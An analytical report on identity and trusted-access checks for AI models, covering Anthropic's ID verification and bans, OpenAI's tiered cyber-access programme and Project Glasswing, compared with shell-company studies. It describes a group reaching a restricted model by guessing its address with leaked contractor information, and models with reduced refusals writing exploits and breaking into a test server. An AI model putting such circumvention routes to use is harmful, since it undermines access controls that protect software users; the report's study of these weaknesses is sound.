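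All of this evidence concerns people who gained access to Claude. Anthropic has not published how many sign-ups its location checks refused, or how many companies never tried to sign up because of its region rules. Those rules may well keep out most law-abiding businesses, but they have clearly not kept out determined competitors.

### Who has to show identification

Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026 "for a few use cases", which it did not specify. According to its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and legal reasons. The company says the checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and comply with the law. Its restricted models for cybersecurity work have separate access rules.

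A company called Persona carries out the checks. An individual needs an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Persona rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital documents. Someone who verifies an organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number.

An original document and a live face are much harder to fake than a ticked box or a card payment. But checking them would not stop a willing accomplice, such as the magician in the fake Biden call.

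A new privacy policy, effective 8 July, lets Anthropic collect more kinds of data. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include facial geometry templates, which are measurements of a face that software can compare with a photograph. According to *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (SC Media, 2026), a spokesperson said that the change applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal. The help page describes a broader practice, since routine checks could include people who weren't suspected of anything.

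#### Objections to the checks

The main privacy objection is that people can replace a leaked password but not their face. Illinois law protects this kind of facial data, as the Miami Herald notes, and other states' laws may too. Users have also criticised how long Persona keeps data, and its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

Anthropic answers that Persona holds the images, and that Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, for example to review an appeal, and does not train models on them. Its promises have become slightly vaguer, though. In an earlier version of *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic said the data stayed between the user, Persona and Anthropic unless the law required otherwise. The newer version of that sentence replaces Persona with unnamed "fraud prevention partners".

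The company has also become less specific about why someone might lose an account after a check. The reasons in the earlier version included signing up from an unsupported location and being under 18. A user-posted comparison, Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, shows the list was still there in June. The newer page gives only "a variety of reasons", including repeated violations of Anthropic's policy or terms.

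#### Bans after a Russian passport

That vagueness mattered in October, when users complained that Anthropic had banned them as soon as they uploaded their Russian passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen with a paid subscription and a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported the same problem. One user received a letter saying that automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" and that staff had confirmed the finding. The letter did not name the violation.

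Anthropic's region policy does not mention citizenship, so a ban for holding a Russian passport would go beyond its published rules. Some banned users may instead have broken those rules in ways they did not mention when they complained online. For example, a Russian in Georgia who works remotely for a company in Moscow is not allowed to use Claude. Some people with Chinese passports passed the identity check, which suggests that nationality alone did not always decide the outcome. Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published its article.

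These cases are anecdotes, and people who passed the check had no reason to post about it. But the cases show how a check meant to prevent abuse can lead to more bans without catching an abuser.

#### Whether the checks reduced misuse

Anthropic has published no figures on how many people it asked for identification, how many passed, or how many gave up. *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, an assessment by the market research firm Forrester, predicts fewer attacks and easier tracking of users.

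The Alibaba campaign ran from May to July, after the identity checks began, so the checks did not prevent it. This is weak evidence against the checks, because nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company asked any of the 3,500 accounts for an identity document.

Comparing verified users with unverified ones would be misleading, since Anthropic asks some people for identification because their accounts look suspicious. Verified users could have a higher misuse rate even if the check worked well. Anthropic could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which flagged accounts to check first, then comparing their later misuse with that of the other flagged accounts, including misuse by people who abandoned the check and opened a new account.

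Even that experiment wouldn't detect misuse that moved elsewhere. Forrester expects some users to switch to companies that don't ask for identification or to run an open-weight model themselves, though some of them will be honest people who don't want a stranger to scan their face.

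## Verified access to restricted cyber capabilities

Anthropic uses identity checks to help decide who may keep using Claude. OpenAI also uses them to decide how much help its models give with hacking. Customers who prove who they are and describe legitimate security work can get answers from OpenAI's models that other people can't, so the customer's stated use matters most here.

Defenders and attackers need many of the same tools. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to try to break into its systems, needs working attack code as much as a criminal does. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find security flaws in their code. The request reads the same whether that person wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, so OpenAI looks for evidence about the customer.

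### From an ID check to specialised models

OpenAI started in April 2025 by verifying organisations that wanted API access to its most advanced models. The check required a government ID from a supported country (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). It was meant to reduce policy violations and misuse, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days (*OpenAI Launches API Organization Verification for Advanced Access*). Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggested other motives, such as preventing theft of the models and linking harmful prompts to real people.

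An ID check establishes who a developer is but reveals little about their plans. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may now also have to describe its activities or how it intends to use OpenAI's products.

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber together with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and added classifiers to detect suspicious activity, but expected both to interfere with some security professionals' work. Individuals could verify their identity to reduce this interference, and a few organisations could get more permissive models by invitation.

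Two months later, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers, whose members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI had trained this version to refuse fewer security tasks and to help analyse compiled programs without their source code, which defenders do to learn what malware does.

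The programme is now called Daybreak. Its newest restricted model is *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which OpenAI announced on 5 November 2026. OpenAI says it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

### What each tier asks for and unlocks

The table follows the help pages that OpenAI had published by November 2026.

| Level | Evidence | What it unlocks | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No cyber-specific check | General models, for work such as secure code review and patching | Standard safeguards |
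| Daybreak Blue | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a hardware security key; for organisations, a review of who they are and what defensive work they plan | Fewer refusals on some general models, for work such as malware analysis | Standard safeguards on the newest models, and no access to cyber models |
| Daybreak Red | Separate approval and stronger verification, for organisations only | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on the newest general models, for work such as penetration testing | Usage policies, some refusals, and a ban on sharing access with outside customers |
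| GPT-6 Cyber | Red approval plus separate approval for this model | The newest cyber model | The same limits, and access only from approved internet addresses |

Software may block a request before the model answers, or the model itself may decline it. Blue mainly relaxes the software blocks. For Red, OpenAI trained separate models to decline less often.

OpenAI demonstrated the difference between access levels in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit (working attack code) for a published vulnerability with ordinary access, but wrote one with trusted access. It then refused to run the exploit against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it and broke into the server, which was a test machine.

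OpenAI later measured the gap for *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) by giving its models advanced requests, such as to bypass a login or combine several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

Blue makes almost no difference for requests this advanced, and whether users get help depends almost entirely on approval for Red. An impostor who passed the individual check would therefore get little extra help with these requests, though the GPT-5.5 example suggests that lower-tier access can still produce a usable exploit. The test doesn't show how often approved customers abuse the models.

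In one published example, a user asks for a program that gets around a Mac's password protection and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. A thief could use those cookies to get into someone's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied and GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did not. The request contained no information about who owned the computer or whether they had agreed, so the customer's approved status was the only assurance against misuse.

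OpenAI says it also controls access through monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. Monitoring is harder when a business has arranged for OpenAI to keep none of its data, and in April OpenAI warned that it might limit such arrangements for its permissive models. Approved customers must switch Daybreak on before they get fewer refusals, so their everyday requests can stay under standard safeguards.

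### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began by giving access to a much smaller group. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had no plans to release the model generally. It gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

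Anthropic argued that such abilities would soon spread to people less committed to using them safely, so the maintainers of important software should find and fix its flaws first. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this work. It also wanted time to develop safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs.

Choosing partners by hand avoids much of the uncertainty about identity, because companies such as Microsoft are well known, but it leaves out anyone Anthropic doesn't think to invite. In June, the company added about 150 organisations that had to meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). Within six months, Anthropic had adopted an arrangement much like OpenAI's. In October, it announced a wider Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, to which security teams can apply, and said existing Glasswing members would move into one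 of them.

### What defenders gain

Ordinary safeguards hinder legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders face high refusal rates across the leading models. But removing the safeguards for everyone would be hard to justify, since OpenAI had just delayed its Astra model after it reached critical hacking abilities in testing. Verified access lets a company help defenders without giving the same help to every anonymous user.

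Anthropic reports that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. OpenAI says it used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome that runs JavaScript code, and more than 400 in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system. These totals don't show how many flaws the same people would have found with ordinary models, and finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it.

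They are also stronger evidence that the models are useful than that the restrictions work. Restricting access helps by preventing criminals from carrying out attacks, and prevented attacks are much harder to count. If comparable models soon become available elsewhere, the restrictions only give defenders extra time, and the value of that time depends on how many flaws they can repair before it runs out.

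OpenAI also argues that identity checks are fair because they provide clear, objective criteria, so the company doesn't decide arbitrarily who may use advanced tools. The argument is persuasive for the identity check itself, but OpenAI also considers an applicant's intended use and ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which both require judgment.

Verified access also makes abusers easier to trace, because OpenAI has checked who they are and monitors their requests. As with Grok on X, being traceable deters people only if the company acts on what it learns.

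### Where verification can fail

#### Identity is not intent

OpenAI acknowledged in May that expanding access responsibly requires more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting, and whether they have permission. An identity check addresses only the first, and people with verified names and real security jobs can still commit crimes. OpenAI can look up whether a security company exists, but it would be much harder to confirm that each server its staff attack belongs to a client who agreed to the attack.

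The declared purpose is also easy to fake. An applicant who wants to break into hospitals can describe the work as penetration testing, which uses many of the same techniques. Monitoring may reveal the difference later, for instance if the target's owner complains or the user starts copying patient records.

#### Stolen and shared accounts

Verification makes an account more valuable to steal, so OpenAI has gradually tightened its sign-in rules. In *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), OpenAI said that individuals with access to its most permissive models would need stronger protection from 1 June 2026. They could use a passkey, a sign-in credential that replaces a password and can be stored in software or on a physical device. OpenAI then decided to require a physical security key, which keeps the credential on the device so that a criminal can't obtain it with a fake login page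 or copy it to another computer.

The sources give different deadlines for the physical key. OpenAI's August announcement and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* both give 1 September, and the Biometric Update article adds that members who missed the deadline would return to standard access. The help pages from November give 1 October for existing individual users. Since these pages are more recent, OpenAI probably extended the deadline for those users by a month.

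A physical key protects an account against theft better than against sharing, because its owner can lend it to a colleague or sell it with the account. OpenAI forbids resale, and each person may verify only one account or organisation, but a group can still get access through one willing member's account.

In the best-known failure, a small group on Discord gained access to Mythos Preview by guessing its web address on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that leaked information about the company's past practices helped the group guess the address. The group still had access about two weeks later. They reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it had found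 no evidence that its core systems were affected.

None of Anthropic's chosen partners was reported to have misused the model. The group entered through a supplier's systems, so the partners' good reputations did not keep it out. The security of restricted access depends on the account of every employee and contractor who can reach the model.

#### Independent researchers

Many security researchers work alone, and the highest tier, Red, is now closed to most of them. In August, OpenAI described both Blue and Red as available to approved individuals. By November, individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few had Red access as exceptions. Blue doesn't reduce refusals on Astra or several other recent models, so most independent researchers get fewer refusals only on older models.

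Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, but OpenAI's troubleshooting page does not list them. A rejected applicant may get another attempt, but support staff cannot overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it.

The rarer abusers are, the more honest applicants a check turns away for each abuser it stops. Suppose that 10,000 people apply, of whom 10 intend harm. A check that rejects 90% of the abusers and 10% of everyone else would stop nine abusers and turn away 999 honest applicants. That could still be worthwhile if one abuser might shut down a hospital, but much less so if the same person could do it with another tool.

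#### Other models

OpenAI predicted in February 2026 that many models with strong cyber abilities would soon be widely available, including open-weight models that attackers could run without anyone's approval. It therefore describes its aim as giving defenders the best tools first, which is more modest than keeping these abilities from attackers permanently.

### What is known about refusals and removals

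OpenAI gave no figures for rejected applications, access withdrawn for abuse, or misuse by verified customers in its launch posts for each stage from February to August 2026 or in its November help pages. Misuse could have occurred without appearing there, especially if it resembled authorised testing.

The removals that OpenAI describes are administrative. Individuals can lose access if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying key. OpenAI also removed access from some Blue users because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not say how many people were affected or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed verification.

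### How identity rules worked for anonymous companies

Finance has required identity checks for much longer, and researchers have tested whether the firms that set up shell companies carry them out. Shell companies exist mainly on paper but can own assets or hold bank accounts. Most have lawful uses, but criminals can use one to hide money if nobody records who controls it. International standards therefore require that the authorities can find the real owner. In practice, this usually depends on whether the firms that set up the companies ask customers for identification.

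For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company to reduce tax, limit liability and keep their business confidential. In each email they asked about the price and, in nearly all versions, which identity documents the firm required, but they did not buy any companies. They assigned different versions of the email at random so that differences in the replies would reflect the customer's apparent risk.

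In 22% of replies, the firm required no identification. In another 26%, it asked for some, but not the certified copy of a photo ID that the researchers counted as full compliance. The next table gives results for four versions of the email in the international sample, as shares of all emails sent.

| Customer | No ID required | Some ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
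| From a low-risk country such as Sweden | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Offered extra money for confidentiality | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Showed warning signs of terrorist financing | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

Firms made offers without requiring identification about as often to customers with obvious signs of corruption as to low-risk ones. They were more cautious about possible terrorist financing, but still did so in about one case in 18. Few of the firms that didn't reply seem to have been screening out suspicious customers, since more than 90% of them also ignored a harmless question from the researchers about whether they were still in business.

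Enforcement appears to matter more than knowing the rules. Quoting the international standard made no significant difference, but in the United States, mentioning that the tax authority enforced disclosure reduced offers without identification from 11.1% to 7.6%. Several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records. Despite their reputation, tax havens also did much better than rich countries.

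The team repeated the experiment in 2020–21, after many governments had tightened their rules. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that the share of emails answered with an offer requiring no identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, while full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds covered different sets of firms, so the decline may not be real, but there was no sign of improvement.

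Users who request restricted cyber capabilities can declare a false purpose if nobody checks it. Public registers of company owners, a popular reform, had the same weakness because owners declared themselves without proof. Britain's register, for example, included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

#### Why compliance is not the same as less crime

The experiment measured whether firms asked for documents, so even perfect compliance would not show that criminals laundered less money. A criminal can pay someone else to show a genuine passport, or use another method to hide the money. Police also have to obtain the records and act on them.

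A criminal needs only one careless firm. If a share *p* of emails leads to an offer without identification, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one such offer after *n* emails is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the international sample, *p*, the chance that a single email succeeds, was 8.4%, so at least one of 50 emails would succeed about 99% of the time. If regulators halved *p* to 4.2%, that figure would still be about 88%. Compliance would have improved greatly, but this would do little to stop a money launderer willing to keep sending emails.

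Only a few companies make the most capable AI models, so shopping around for one is harder. A strict check at each of these companies could achieve more than the same check at thousands of small firms, at least until a good enough open-weight model appears. AI companies can also see what customers do after approval, while a firm that sells a shell company may never learn how the buyer uses it.

OpenAI could use that advantage to test its own checks. People it rejects can keep their ordinary accounts, so it could compare how often rejected and approved applicants later make clearly malicious requests under the same standard safeguards. A much higher rate among rejected applicants would suggest that the checks reject the right people, though the comparison would miss anyone who had moved to another company's model.
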